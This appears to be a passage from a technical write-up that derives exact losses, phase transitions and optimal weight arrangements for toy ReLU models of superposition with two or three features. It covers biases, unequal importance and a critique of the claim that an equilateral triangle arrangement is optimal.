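The transition is first-order, as it was in the comparison of three fixed candidates, but the evidence is much stronger because this comparison covers all weights. As p rises through 0.582, the best weights jump from about (1.06, −1.06) to (0.71, 0.71), and the slope of the lowest loss drops from 0.36 to 0.04.

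### Dropping a feature is not even a stationary point

The setting W = [1, 0] lies on the border between a same-sign region and an opposite-sign region, and the loss has a kink there. To see what happens on the same-sign side, keep the total squared length t at 1 and let the second weight grow. The same-sign formula becomes

L = p/3 − (p²/2)w₁w₂

This starts falling with slope −p²/2 as soon as w₂ leaves zero, and keeps falling until the two weights are equal. So a downhill path leads from the solution that drops a feature to the averaging solution.

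With W = [1, 0.1], the second output is a tenth of x₁ plus a hundredth of x₂. The value of x₁ carries no information about x₂, but x₂ is positive on average, so when x₁ is active, a small positive guess is better than zero. The guess adds error when x₂ is zero, but that error grows with the square of the small weight, while the benefit grows in proportion to the weight. At S = 0.5, raising the second weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.167 to 0.154.

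A network with a bias would guess x₂ directly by always outputting its mean. Without a bias, the network can output something positive only when h is non-zero, so the active first feature serves as a crude substitute for the bias. Taken as far as possible, this substitution gives the averaging solution, which has loss p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping a feature and using the best bias.

At W = [1, 0], the loss surface is flat to first order on the opposite-sign side, since changing the second weight from 0 to a small negative value −c changes the loss only by terms of order c² and higher. At S = 0.5, for example, moving from W = [1, 0] to W = [1, −0.1] lowers the loss only from 0.167 to 0.166.

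The same formulas show that, with equal importance and no bias, partly storing a feature, with weights such as [1, −0.5], is not best at any sparsity. For a fixed ratio r between the lengths of the weights, the opposite-sign loss is a quadratic in a², so we can minimise over the overall scale and get a loss that depends only on r. At S = 0.5, this loss is 0.167 at r = 0, 0.130 at r = 0.5 and 0.081 at r = 1. It also falls steadily at S = 0.3. On very dense data, it rises slightly before falling. At S = 0, it goes from 0.333 at r = 0 to 0.340 near r = 0.35, then down to 0.292 at r = 1. The peak is a saddle point (a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another). Gerraty's slides miss it because they place every critical point of the region on the line r = 1, but their comparison of the two solutions is still correct because the saddle point isn't a minimum.

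### McGrath's "confused feature" regime

Tom McGrath had found the same pair of solutions by exact calculation a year earlier, in his comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He plotted loss surfaces for several combinations of sparsity and importance, and most had minima close to one of the three fixed candidates. In the exception, which he called the "confused feature" regime, both weights were near 1/√2. This regime occurred at low sparsity when both features were important.

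Gerraty's critical point is at exactly (1/√2, 1/√2), which identifies this regime as the averaging solution. McGrath wrote the values as approximate, which is right when the importances differ, because the weights are then not exactly equal. He noted that this resembles another result in the same paper, where correlated features collapse together, except that here the collapse happens without correlation. The E[x₁x₂] term explains the resemblance.

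McGrath reported that the switch between the antipodal and confused-feature solutions appears to be discontinuous, and Gerraty's formulas confirm this for equal importance. Between two of McGrath's plots, however, the minimum moves smoothly through weight space as the sparsity changes. He offered this as the explanation for a blurry patch in the phase diagram of trained networks, around the point where the three fixed candidates meet. This is plausible, but the trained networks had a bias and his calculation leaves it out. In the exact bias-free solution, the best solution at the meeting point itself (S = 0 and equal importance) is the averaging solution, not any of the three candidates.

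Shi and colleagues cite McGrath's calculation to make the more general point that a phase diagram drawn from trained networks shows the solutions that training reached, which need not be the best ones.

### Both minima exist at every sparsity

The best solution changes where the two losses cross, but the other solution still exists. To find out whether it is still a local minimum, we need the second derivatives of the loss. If the slope is zero at a point and the surface curves upwards in every direction, any small change to the weights raises the loss, so training that reaches that point stays there.

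For both solutions, the two natural directions are to lengthen or shorten both weights together, and to lengthen one while shortening the other. Gerraty's second derivatives, rewritten in terms of p and S, are as follows.

| Solution | Both weights change length together | One lengthens, the other shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (2p/3)(7 − 3S) | p² |
| Antipodal pair | (p/3)(3 + 5S) | p(3 + 2S + 59S²)/(6(1 + 3S)) |

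Every entry is positive for all S below 1, so both solutions are local minima at every sparsity. The critical value of 0.418 is only where the global minimum switches from one to the other. The point W = [0, 0] is a local maximum.

At S = 0.95, the loss has a curvature of only 0.0025 in the weaker direction at the averaging solution, compared with about 0.13 in both directions at the pair. On sparse data, the averaging solution therefore lies in a long, almost flat valley. It is still a minimum, and the same-sign formula shows that training can easily end up in it.

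Suppose training follows the slope of the exact loss downhill in very small steps, starting from two weights of the same sign with t below 2. At any fixed ratio of the weights, the loss is lowest at t = 1, so t moves towards 1. At any fixed t below 2, making the weights more equal lowers the loss. The weights therefore stay inside this region and end at the averaging solution, however sparse the data. If the starting signs are random and independent, this happens in half the runs with small starting weights. At S = 0.95, those runs finish with about 19 times the loss of the antipodal pair.

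Some starts with opposite signs also lead to the averaging solution. When w₁ = a is below 1 and w₂ is only just negative, the slope pushes w₂ up through zero with a strength of p²a(1 − a²)/2. At S = 0.5, W = [0.5, −0.01] is one such start. So more than half of small random starts lead to the averaging solution, even where it is much worse than the other solution.

McGrath had observed this kind of imbalance on his surfaces, writing that the global minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to it) than a local one, especially near a transition. He also suggested that larger models have several minima too, and that hops between them could explain the sudden "energy level" jumps that Elhage and colleagues saw during training. The two-feature calculation doesn't test that suggestion. In this model, following the slope of the exact loss never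 leads from one minimum to the other, so a hop would need large steps or noise from estimating the loss on a limited sample of inputs.

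## How do a bias and unequal importance move the threshold?

The exact solution above covers two equally important features in a network without a bias. Elhage and colleagues include a bias because it lets the network output the expected value of a feature it doesn't store, and because a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference. With two features in one dimension, nearly all of the bias's effect comes from outputting the expected value, which is enough to remove the threshold at equal importance. Unequal importance brings a threshold back, and for rare features we can calculate it by hand.

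### The fixed pair against a dropped feature with a bias

The average squared error on a dropped feature falls from p/3 to p/3 − p²/4 when the network outputs the feature's mean, p/2. The notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition* shows a linear network learning to output this mean when trained on two features, one a tenth as important as the other. On dense data, the network outputs about 0.5 for the less important feature. At S = 0.8, where p/2 is 0.1, the bias moves close to zero.

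Dropping the extra feature therefore costs I(p/3 − p²/4), and the pair W = [1, −1] with zero bias still costs p²(1 + I)/6. For I ≤ 1 the pair has the lower loss when

p²(1 + I)/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4)

Multiplying by 12/p gives 2p(1 + I) + 3pI < 4I, so the condition is

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For I above 1 the network drops the first feature instead, and replacing I by 1/I gives p < 4/(5 + 2I).

| Importance I | Threshold for p without a bias | Threshold for p when the dropped feature has its best bias |
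|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.0195 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

The bias matters when features are common, because always guessing the mean, p/2, then noticeably reduces the error. For unimportant features, the threshold is at small p, where the mean is close to zero, and both columns approach p = 2I.

The same steps work for any non-negative distribution of active values. If μ is the mean of an active feature, the pair has the lower loss when p[(1 + I)E[min²] + Iμ²] < I·E[x²]. For features that always equal 1 when active, this gives p < 1/3 at equal importance, which agrees with the correction to Shi and colleagues' two-valued example. Guo and colleagues make the same comparison for a network with many features, adding one antipodal partner to a set of features that each have a dedicated dimension. They need only the case of very small p, where the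 gain from storing the additional feature is proportional to p and the interference is proportional to p², so using only dedicated dimensions is never optimal.

At equal importance, the threshold is p = 4/7, or S = 3/7 ≈ 0.429. The fixed pair also overtakes the averaging solution at this point, because the averaging solution has the same loss as dropping a feature and outputting its mean.

The threshold of S ≈ 0.418 comes from comparing a dropped feature that has a bias with a pair that has none, so it doesn't show that a bias leaves the threshold roughly unchanged.

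### With a bias, clipping always favours opposite signs

Gerraty and McGrath both leave out the bias, so the following result is derived here from the definitions. At equal importance, for every S strictly between 0 and 1, some antipodal network has a lower loss than either dropping or averaging.

Without the ReLU and with the best bias, all weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1 have the same loss at equal importance, σ² = p/3 − p²/4, which is the variance of one feature. The hidden value keeps the variation along one direction and loses the variation at right angles to it. Because the two features are independent and have equal variance, the loss is the same whichever direction is kept. The notebook's runs with a linear network, dense data and equal importance fit this result, since the error hardly changes from run to run even though the angle of W does.

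Now put the ReLU back and leave W and b as they are. The only outputs that change are the negative ones, which become zero. The target x is never negative, so if an output y is below zero,

(x − y)² = x² + 2x|y| + y² ≥ x² + y²

Clipping a negative output to zero reduces the error to x², a decrease of at least y². The ReLU therefore never increases the error, and it lowers the expected error whenever negative outputs occur with positive probability.

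They never occur for W = [1, 0], whose outputs are x₁ and p/2, or for the averaging solution, whose outputs are both (x₁ + x₂)/2. The error of these solutions stays at σ², and no other bias or length lowers it. For W = [1, 0], the second output is a constant, and the variance is the smallest average squared error any constant can have. With equal weights of the same sign, both outputs depend only on x₁ + x₂. By symmetry, the best estimate of either feature from that sum is half of it, which the averaging solution already outputs.

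For W = [1/√2, −1/√2], things are different. Here the mean of the hidden value is zero, so the best linear bias is p/2 on both outputs:

x′₁ = ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2 + p/2), x′₂ = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2 + p/2)

When only the second feature is active and x₂ > p, the first output would be −(x₂ − p)/2 without the ReLU. The correct value is zero, so clipping removes the whole error. The average saving on such inputs, multiplied by their probability, is

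pS ∫ₚ¹ (x − p)²/4 dx = pS(1 − p)³/12 = S⁴p/12

The other output saves the same amount when only the first feature is active. The total gain is therefore at least S⁴p/6, which is positive for every S between 0 and 1.

Inputs with both features active add a little more. Write d = x₂ − x₁ − p, so that the first output would be −d/2 whenever d is positive. The saving is then d²/4 + x₁d, and integrating it over the region where d > 0 gives S⁴/16. With two outputs and probability p², that adds p²S⁴/8. The exact loss of this network is

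L = p/3 − p²/4 − S⁴p/6 − S⁴p²/8

At S = 0.5, both biases in the antipodal network are 0.25. For the input (0, 0.8), its outputs before clipping are −0.15 and 0.65, and clipping raises the first to zero, its correct value. The squared error is 0.0225, compared with 0.3025 for a network that stores x₁ and outputs 0.25 for x₂. The antipodal network has a larger error on empty inputs, where it outputs 0.25 twice instead of once. Averaged over all inputs, its loss is 0.097, compared with 0.104 for the other network.

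At S = 0 this particular gain disappears because (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2 can't be negative, but dropping and averaging are still not quite optimal. The weights W = [0.928, −0.371], again of length 1, do slightly better with their best linear biases of 0.241 and 0.603. On the input (0, 1) the first output would be −0.10, so clipping helps a little on inputs near that corner. Integrated over those inputs, clipping reduces the loss of 0.0833 by about 0.00007. A difference that small would be hard to find in training. In the notebook's experiment on dense data, the ReLU network learns something similar to the linear solution.

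### What happens to the antipodal pair

The unit-length pair is convenient for the argument but far from the best choice on sparse data, where weights close to ±1 do much better. To see how the bias changes the best pair, let both weights have squared length s, with opposite signs, and give both outputs the same bias b between 0 and s. Write c = b/s. The average squared error on the first output is then

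- b² when neither feature is active
- (1 − s)²/3 − (1 − s)b + b² when only the first is active
- b³/(3s) when only the second is active
- 1/3 − s[c + 1/6 + (1 − c)⁴/12] + s²[1/6 + c² − (1 − c)⁴/12] when both are active

The last line holds because the difference d = x₁ − x₂ has density 1 − |d| between −1 and 1, and x₁ has mean (1 + d)/2 given d. The second output has the same errors with the features exchanged, so the loss is twice the sum of the four lines weighted by S², pS, pS and p². For a fixed c the loss is quadratic in s, so minimizing it only requires a search over c.

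| Sparsity S | Dropping or averaging | Weights ±0.71, bias p/2 | Best equal and opposite weights | Their bias | Their loss | Best pair without a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.111 | 0.109 | ±0.76 | 0.33 | 0.108 | 0.156 |
| 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.106 | ±0.87 | 0.22 | 0.099 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.097 | ±0.97 | 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| 0.8 | 0.057 | 0.041 | ±1.01 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

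As the data become denser, the best antipodal weights get longer without a bias and shorter with one. The pair's outputs are too low when both features are active, and a positive bias corrects this with less added error than longer weights do. On sparse data the bias barely lowers the loss, because it adds an error to every empty input.

The jump at S = 0.418 has also disappeared from this family. The weights shorten and the bias grows gradually as S falls from 0.8 to 0.3, with no point at which one solution replaces another. (This search covers only equal and opposite weights with a shared bias. Near S = 0 the lopsided weights above do slightly better, so a change of shape has to occur somewhere on dense data.)

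With a bias and equal importance, there is no threshold, and the network stores both features gradually better as sparsity increases. At S = 0.3, the best pair in the table explains only 51% of each feature's variance, barely more than the averaging solution's 50%. It explains 63% at S = 0.5 and about 88% at S = 0.8. Any sparsity chosen as the start of superposition therefore depends on the accuracy required.

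### Unequal importance when features are rare

The last page of Gerraty's slides covers unequal importance. It gives the loss as an integral and plots its contours, but doesn't solve for the minima. The solution is short in the limit where p goes to zero with κ = I/p fixed. We keep I and p of similar size because the fixed-weight threshold for small I is p = 2I.

Keep the first weight at 1, give the extra feature the weight −u with u between 0 and 1, and set the bias to zero for now. The outputs are

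x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ux₂), x′₂ = u·ReLU(ux₂ − x₁)

If only the first feature is active, both outputs are correct. If only the extra feature is active, the first output is correctly zero and the second is u²x₂, which gives a loss of I(1 − u²)²/3. This second case has probability pS, which is close to p, so with I = κp it contributes about κp²(1 − u²)²/3 to the total loss.

If both are active, the first output is too low by ux₂, or by x₁ if that is smaller. For a given value of k = ux₂, the average of min(x₁, k)² over x₁ is

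∫₀ᵏ x² dx + k²(1 − k) = k² − 2k³/3

Averaging over x₂ turns this into u²/3 − u³/6, and the inputs have probability p². The second output is wrong here too, but its error carries the weight I, so it contributes only at order p³. Altogether,

L/p² ≈ u²/3 − u³/6 + κ(1 − u²)²/3

The first two terms are the damage to the important feature, and the last is the extra feature's remaining error. Setting u = 1 gives 1/6 and setting u = 0 gives κ/3. These are equal at κ = 1/2, which is again the fixed-weight threshold p = 2I.

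Adjusting the other parameters changes the loss only by terms of order p³ or smaller:

- A positive bias on the first output adds its square to the loss on nearly every input, while its benefit is limited to the fraction p² where both features are active. The best value is of order p² and gains about p⁴. A negative bias only lowers outputs that are already correct or too low.
- A bias on the extra output gains at most Ip²/4, which is of order p³.
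- Changing the first weight by a small δ costs about pδ² on inputs where the first feature is alone and gains about p²δ where both are active. The best δ is of order p, and the gain is of order p³.

A positive extra weight cannot be optimal in this limit. It would make the first output wrong whenever the extra feature is active alone, adding about pu²/3 to the loss, which is larger than the other terms by a factor of 1/p.

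### The jump from 0 to 0.586

Differentiating the formula for L/p² gives

u[2/3 − u/2 − (4κ/3)(1 − u²)] = 0

One solution is u = 0, the dropped feature. The others satisfy

κ = (4 − 3u)/(8(1 − u²))

As u rises from zero, the right-hand side falls from 1/2 to a lowest value and then grows without limit. The lowest value occurs where 3u² − 8u + 3 = 0, at u = (4 − √7)/3 ≈ 0.451 and κ = (4 + √7)/16 ≈ 0.415. Below this κ, dropping the extra feature is the only minimum. Just above it, there is a second minimum at u > 0.451, separated from u = 0 by a low barrier.

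The new minimum starts out worse than dropping. To find where it becomes better, set the loss equal to its value at u = 0 and divide by u²/6:

2 − u = 2κ(2 − u²), so κ = (2 − u)/(2(2 − u²))

The smallest κ for which any u satisfies this is the crossing point. Differentiating gives u² − 4u + 2 = 0, and the root below 1 is u = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Substituting it back,

κ = (2 + √2)/8 ≈ 0.427

The best extra weight is zero until the importance reaches 0.427p, where it jumps to −0.586. For a fixed importance I, storing the extra feature lowers the loss when the activity p is below 4(2 − √2)I ≈ 2.34I, compared with 2I when the weights are fixed at ±1.

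After the jump, the weight keeps growing toward 1 as κ increases. It is 0.67 at κ = 0.45, 0.75 at κ = 0.5 and 0.92 at κ = 1. The comparison of fixed candidates correctly showed that the weight jumps, but it made the jump too large, since more than 40% of the change happens smoothly afterwards. McGrath's surfaces may show this kind of growth, because their minimum moves smoothly with sparsity between two of his plots, although his plots don't use the small-p limit.

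At the jump, the network outputs only u² ≈ 34% of the extra feature's value when only that feature is active, but this removes 57% of its squared error. The short weight limits the damage to the important feature, because the error on that feature grows roughly with u².

The cause of the jump is visible if we expand the loss in powers of u:

L/p² ≈ κ/3 + (1 − 2κ)u²/3 − u³/6 + κu⁴/3

Without the cubic term, the best u² would be 1 − 1/(2κ), which rises continuously from zero at κ = 1/2. The cubic term comes from inputs where ux₂ exceeds x₁. For these inputs, the ReLU sets the first output to zero, so the error can't exceed x₁, and storing the extra feature strongly adds less error than the quadratic term alone implies. This limit reduces the error much more at a weight of 0.586 than at a weight of 0.1.

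Physicists use polynomials like this to describe first-order transitions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how attention learns to copy, gives a standard version with a negative fourth-order term and a positive sixth-order one. In that version, the old minimum can stay locally stable while the best solution moves elsewhere. The toy model behaves the same way with a negative cubic term and a positive quartic one.

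In the toy model of Redwood Research's *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), the diagram of importance and sparsity has a line of discontinuous changes, but the transition becomes continuous at higher sparsity. In the tied ReLU model with two features, the transition stays discontinuous however sparse the data become, provided the importance shrinks in proportion.

### Where both solutions are stable

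Dropping the extra feature remains a local minimum until the coefficient of u² changes sign, at κ = 1/2. Between κ = 0.415 and κ = 0.5 the loss therefore has two minima, one with the feature dropped and one with it partly stored. For an extra feature of importance 0.01, this range corresponds to activities between 2.0% and 2.4%.

The barrier between the minima is low. At κ = 0.427 the loss exceeds its value at either minimum by κp²u²(0.586 − u)²/3. This excess peaks halfway between them, at u = 0.293, at about 0.001p², or 0.7% of the loss. Exact gradient descent would still stop at whichever minimum it reached first. A run that starts close to u = 0 would leave the feature dropped up to κ = 0.5, even though storing it gives a lower loss from 0.427 on. If the importance were lowered slowly after training, the feature would stay partly stored down to κ = 0.415.

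The table gives the leading-order formula's results for features that are active 1% of the time (p = 0.01). Losses are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Importance I | κ | Extra weight at the stored minimum | Loss if dropped | Loss at the stored minimum | Loss of [1, −1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | 0.40 | none exists | 1.33 | – | 1.67 |
| 0.0042 | 0.42 | −0.54 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 0.0045 | 0.45 | −0.67 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
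| 0.0050 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 0.0100 | 1.00 | −0.92 | 3.33 | 1.60 | 1.67 |

At I = 0.0045, none of the three fixed candidates is optimal. W = [1, 0] is the best of them, but W = [1, −0.67] has a lower loss. For the input (0.8, 0.5), it outputs 0.47 for the first feature, which is closer to the correct 0.8 than the full pair's 0.3. For (0, 0.8), it outputs only 0.36 for the extra feature, while the full pair outputs exactly 0.8. The improvement on the first feature outweighs the added error on the extra feature because the first feature counts over 200 times as much.

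The neglected terms are small at this activity. Including them at I = 0.0045 gives 1.46 for W = [1, −0.67] without a bias and 1.49 for dropping the extra feature with its best bias, so the order is unchanged. The largest corrections raise the threshold by about 0.52p², from I = 0.00427 to about 0.0043. At p = 0.1 the same correction is about 12% of the threshold, so the limiting formula is only a rough guide there.

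Strictly speaking, a bias also raises the stability limit of the dropped solution from κ = 1/2 to κ ≈ 1, or I ≈ p. If the extra weight is much smaller than p, the extra output stays positive even when the first feature is active, because its bias of about p/2 outweighs the interference. The ReLU then has no effect on that output, which is also wrong by ux₁ whenever the first feature is active. This halves the benefit of storing, from 2κp²u²/3 to κp²u²/3, while the damage to the first feature is still p²u²/3. The dropped solution therefore remains a local minimum between κ = 1/2 and κ = 1, but the dip around it is at most of order p⁴ deep. At p = 0.01 that is no more than about 10⁻⁸, compared with a total loss above 10⁻⁵, so slight noise in training would carry the weights out of it.

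## How are three or four features arranged in two dimensions?

With two hidden dimensions, there is more than one way for features to share a dimension, and features can also lie at angles other than 180° to each other. Elhage and colleagues study the smallest such case, three features in two dimensions. The first two features have importance 1, and the third, the extra feature, has importance I.

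### Four candidates, named by what they ignore

Any W that maps three features to two hidden values has a direction v in the input space with Wv = 0, so adding a multiple of v to the input leaves the hidden values unchanged. Elhage and colleagues name each candidate W after this direction. With W ⊥ [0, 1, 1], for example, increasing the second and third features equally doesn't change the hidden values, because their columns in W are exact opposites.

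The losses follow from the two-feature results, since features at right angles do not interfere. With zero bias and columns of length 1, a dropped feature of importance Iᵢ adds Iᵢp/3 to the loss, an antipodal pair adds p²(Iᵢ + Iⱼ)/6, and a feature with a dedicated dimension adds nothing.

| Ignored direction | Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | Extra feature dropped, other two dedicated | Ip/3 |
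| [1, 0, 0] | First feature dropped, other two dedicated | p/3 |
| [0, 1, 1] | Extra feature paired with the second, first dedicated | p²(1 + I)/6 |
| [1, 1, 0] | First two paired, extra feature dedicated | p²/3 |

*Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, a blog post, works through the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.6). Dropping the third feature gives (0.2, 0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.36. Pairing the second and third gives (0.2, 0.2, −0.2) before the ReLU and (0.2, 0.2, 0) after it, with a squared error of 0.72. But pairing reconstructs both features exactly when only one of them is active.

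The ignored direction does not fix the lengths of the columns. For two features the paper writes W = [1, −1], so the lengths are 1, and the table makes the same choice for three. Another natural choice is to project the three input axes onto the plane perpendicular to the ignored direction. Each member of a pair then has length 1/√2, and at equal importance the pair's loss is p/6 + 7p²/24, which is the two-feature loss from the earlier sections with squared length s = 1/2. On sparse data the projected pair removes only half of the loss from dropping a feature, while the pair with length 1 removes nearly all of it.

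### The three-feature phase diagram

When I < 1, pairing the extra feature gives a lower loss than pairing the other two, because (1 + I)/6 < 1/3. The only remaining alternative is to drop the extra feature. Pairing it gives a lower loss than dropping it when p < 2I/(1 + I), the same threshold as with two features.

The diagram changes for I above 1, because an important extra feature can have one dimension to itself while the other two features share the other. This arrangement has a loss of p²/3, which is lower than the loss of p/3 from dropping one of those two, at every p below 1 and whatever the value of I.

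| Importance I | Best candidate on sparse data | Activity p at which it stops being best | Best candidate on denser data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Extra feature paired | 0.18 | Extra feature dropped |
| 0.5 | Extra feature paired | 0.67 | Extra feature dropped |
| 2 | Extra feature dedicated, others paired | 1 | – |
| 10 | Extra feature dedicated, others paired | 1 | – |

Drawn on the same axes as the two-feature diagram, this diagram has the same curved boundary in its left half, but its right half is a single region. A vertical line at I = 1 separates the region where the extra feature is paired from the region where it has a dedicated dimension. Across this line, the length of the extra feature's column stays at 1, but its overlap with another feature falls abruptly from full to zero. The transition is also first-order, because the slope of the lowest loss with respect to I drops from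 p²/6 to 0.

When three features have different importances, putting the two least important ones in the same dimension adds the least loss, and the most important feature has its own dimension. In Elhage and colleagues' networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, superposition likewise began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last.

The fourth candidate, W ⊥ [1, 0, 0], is never strictly best on this list. It becomes best in a region once each dropped feature has its best bias, which lowers the loss from dropping the first feature to p/3 − p²/4. For I above 1, this is less than p²/3 when p is above 4/7. On the left half, the boundary moves to p = 4I/(2 + 5I), as it did with two features.

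On dense data, the best network is not on the list even without a bias. The best two-feature network for such data averages the two features, and adding a dedicated dimension for a third feature gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4 at equal importance. Without the ReLU, every projection that ignores a direction perpendicular to [1, 1, 1] has this same loss. One of them ignores [2, −1, −1] and has an inner product of −1/6 between the second and third features. When only the third is active, the ReLU clips the negative second output to zero, so by the earlier clipping argument this network has a lower loss than the averaging one at every p.

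### The missing triangle

Elhage and colleagues mention one more solution, W ⊥ [1, 1, 1], which puts all three features in superposition, but they leave it out of the comparison. At equal importance, its symmetric form has three columns of length 1 at 120° to each other, so every inner product is −1/2.

Shi and colleagues use this triangle as an example. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the outputs before clipping are (t, −t/2, −t/2). The ReLU sets both negative numbers to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If all three features have the same value t, the three columns cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so the network outputs (0, 0, 0). No decoder could tell this input from an empty one, because both produce the same hidden vector.

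A pair plus a dedicated dimension also reconstructs every input with one active feature exactly, as does any arrangement in between whose columns have length 1 and are at least 90° apart. Since all of these arrangements have zero loss on those inputs, which one is best depends on the inputs with two active features.

### What a pair costs at any angle

Suppose two columns of length 1 have inner product −c, where c is between 0 and 1. When both features are active, the outputs are

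x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − cx₂), x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − cx₁)

The first output has the same form as in the calculation for unequal importance, with c in place of u, so its average squared error is c²/3 − c³/6. The second output has the same average error, so at equal importance the pair costs

f(c) = 2c²/3 − c³/3

whenever both of its features are active. At c = 1 this is 1/3, the antipodal value. At c = 1/2 it is 1/8.

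For features that always equal 1 when active, both outputs are 1 − c, so the squared error is 2c². The difference between the two formulas determines which arrangement is best.

### Uniform values favour the pair

The triangle has three pairs, each costing 1/8, so inputs with two active features contribute 3p²S/8 to its loss. (The third output is correctly zero on these inputs, because both active features push it down.)

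When all three features are active, the first output is too low by the smaller of x₁ and y, where y = (x₂ + x₃)/2. Averaging over x₁ first, as for unequal importance, gives a squared error of E[y²] − 2E[y³]/3. For two uniform values, E[y²] = 7/24 and E[y³] = 3/16, which gives 7/24 − 1/8 = 1/6 per output and 1/2 in total. The triangle's full loss is therefore

L = 3p²S/8 + p³/2 = 3p²/8 + p³/8

When two of the three features share one dimension and the third has its own, the loss is p²/3, which is lower than the triangle's at every activity p. The triangle's loss is 12.5% higher on very sparse data and 50% higher at p = 1.

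Allowing longer columns helps the triangle more than the pair but doesn't change the order. With a common squared length s, the triangle's loss becomes

L = pS²(1 − s)² + p²S(2 − 41s/16 + 15s²/16) + p³(1 − 11s/16 + 3s²/16)

which is quadratic in s, so its minimum is easy to find. The table compares it with the best pair length from Gerraty's formula, with the third feature in a dimension of its own.

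| Sparsity S | Triangle, length 1 | Pair plus dedicated, length 1 | Triangle, best length | Pair plus dedicated, best pair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| 0.8 | 0.0160 | 0.0133 | 0.0151 | 0.0132 |
| 0.95 | 0.00095 | 0.00083 | 0.00094 | 0.00083 |

The input (0.8, 0.5, 0) illustrates the pair's advantage. The triangle outputs (0.55, 0.1, 0), with a squared error of 0.22. If the first two features are paired, the output is (0.3, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5, but if either of them has the dedicated dimension, the error is zero. Averaged over the three choices of pair, the error is 0.17, less than the triangle's. Any two features can interfere in the triangle, but only the paired features interfere in the other arrangement, and the error in each of their outputs can't exceed the smaller of their two values.

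### No angle in between does better

An intermediate arrangement might still beat both. For uniform values on sparse data, a short argument rules this out. Call the three inner products −c₁, −c₂ and −c₃, with no c negative, and write P = c₁c₂c₃. Three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the determinant of WᵀW is zero, which gives

c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + 2P = 1

The total cost of the three pairs is f(c₁) + f(c₂) + f(c₃). Subtract 1/3, the cost of the antipodal pair, and use the identity to replace the 1. What remains is

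⅓ [ c₁²(1 − c₁) + c₂²(1 − c₂) + c₃²(1 − c₃) − 2P ]

To show that this is never negative, we use the identity 1 − c₁² = c₂² + c₃² + 2P. Since c₂² + c₃² ≥ 2c₂c₃, the identity gives 1 − c₁² ≥ 2c₂c₃(1 + c₁). Dividing by 1 + c₁ gives 1 − c₁ ≥ 2c₂c₃, and multiplying by c₁² gives c₁²(1 − c₁) ≥ 2Pc₁. The same holds for c₂ and c₃, so the bracket is at least 2P(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 1).

The sum c₁ + c₂ + c₃ is at least 1, because its square is 1 − 2P + 2(c₁c₂ + c₂c₃ + c₃c₁) and each of those products is at least P. The bracket is zero only when one c is 1 and the other two are 0. In that arrangement, two features share one dimension as a pair and the third has the other dimension to itself.

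This argument assumes zero bias, columns of length 1 and no positive overlaps, but relaxing those assumptions matters little when p is small. Changing a length or a positive overlap by δ adds about pδ² to the loss from inputs with one active feature and reduces the rest of the loss by at most about p²δ. The best δ is of order p, so the reduction is of order p³. Adding a bias reduces the loss by no more than that. For sufficiently sparse uniform features of equal importance, the best network therefore uses a pair and a dedicated dimension.

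The result also covers unequal importance. Each pair's loss is f(c) times the average importance of its two features. That average is at least (1 + I)/2 for I ≤ 1 and at least 1 for I ≥ 1, so the total loss is at least (1 + I)/6 or 1/3, respectively. These values are already in the phase diagram. Leaving out W ⊥ [1, 1, 1] therefore did not make the sparse part of the diagram wrong, except for the partial storage that appears when I is about as small as p.

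### Features that always equal 1 favour the triangle

With two-valued features the ranking reverses. The three pairs together cost

2(c₁² + c₂² + c₃²) = 2 − 4P

which is lowest when the product P is largest. That happens at the triangle, where P = 1/8 and the cost is 3/2. For a pair plus a dedicated dimension, P is zero and the cost is 2, the highest value possible among these arrangements.

The table gives both losses, in units of p², for different angles between the first two features. The third feature stays at equal angles to both.

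| Angle between the first two | Angle to the third | Cost, uniform values | Cost, always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 135° | 0.431 | 2 |
| 120° (triangle) | 120° | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 150° | 105° | 0.361 | 1.77 |
| 180° (pair plus dedicated) | 90° | 0.333 | 2 |

When two active features both equal 1, the triangle outputs 0.5 for each, while an antipodal pair outputs zero for each. The squared error is 0.5 for the triangle and 2 for the antipodal pair, so the triangle has lower total error even though it has three interfering pairs instead of one.

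The triangle can have a lower loss than the pair even when active values differ. If active values are uniform between 0.5 and 1, half of one active feature's value never exceeds the other's value, so the triangle's output for each is too low by half the other's value. The triangle's loss is then 3E[x²]/2 = 0.875, compared with 2E[min²] = 0.917 for the pair. If the values are exponentially distributed, the pair has the lower loss, at 1 compared with 4/3 for the triangle.

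Even with two-valued features, the triangle is best only on sparse data, because it loses everything when all three are active. Its full loss is

L = (3/2)p²S + 3p³ = (3/2)p²(1 + p)

The triangle's loss is below the pair's 2p² when p < 1/3. Dropping one feature and outputting its mean gives a loss of p(1 − p), and all three losses are equal at p = 1/3. Of these three networks, the triangle is best below p = 1/3 and dropping a feature is best above it, so the pair never has the lowest loss alone.

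### The claim that a triangle is optimal

Elhage and colleagues remark that, for three equally important and equally sparse features, it doesn't seem surprising that the best strategy is an equilateral triangle. The calculations above contradict this for their own uniform data when the features are sparse. They make the remark while discussing how polytopes correspond to matrices WᵀW, and give no loss calculation for it.

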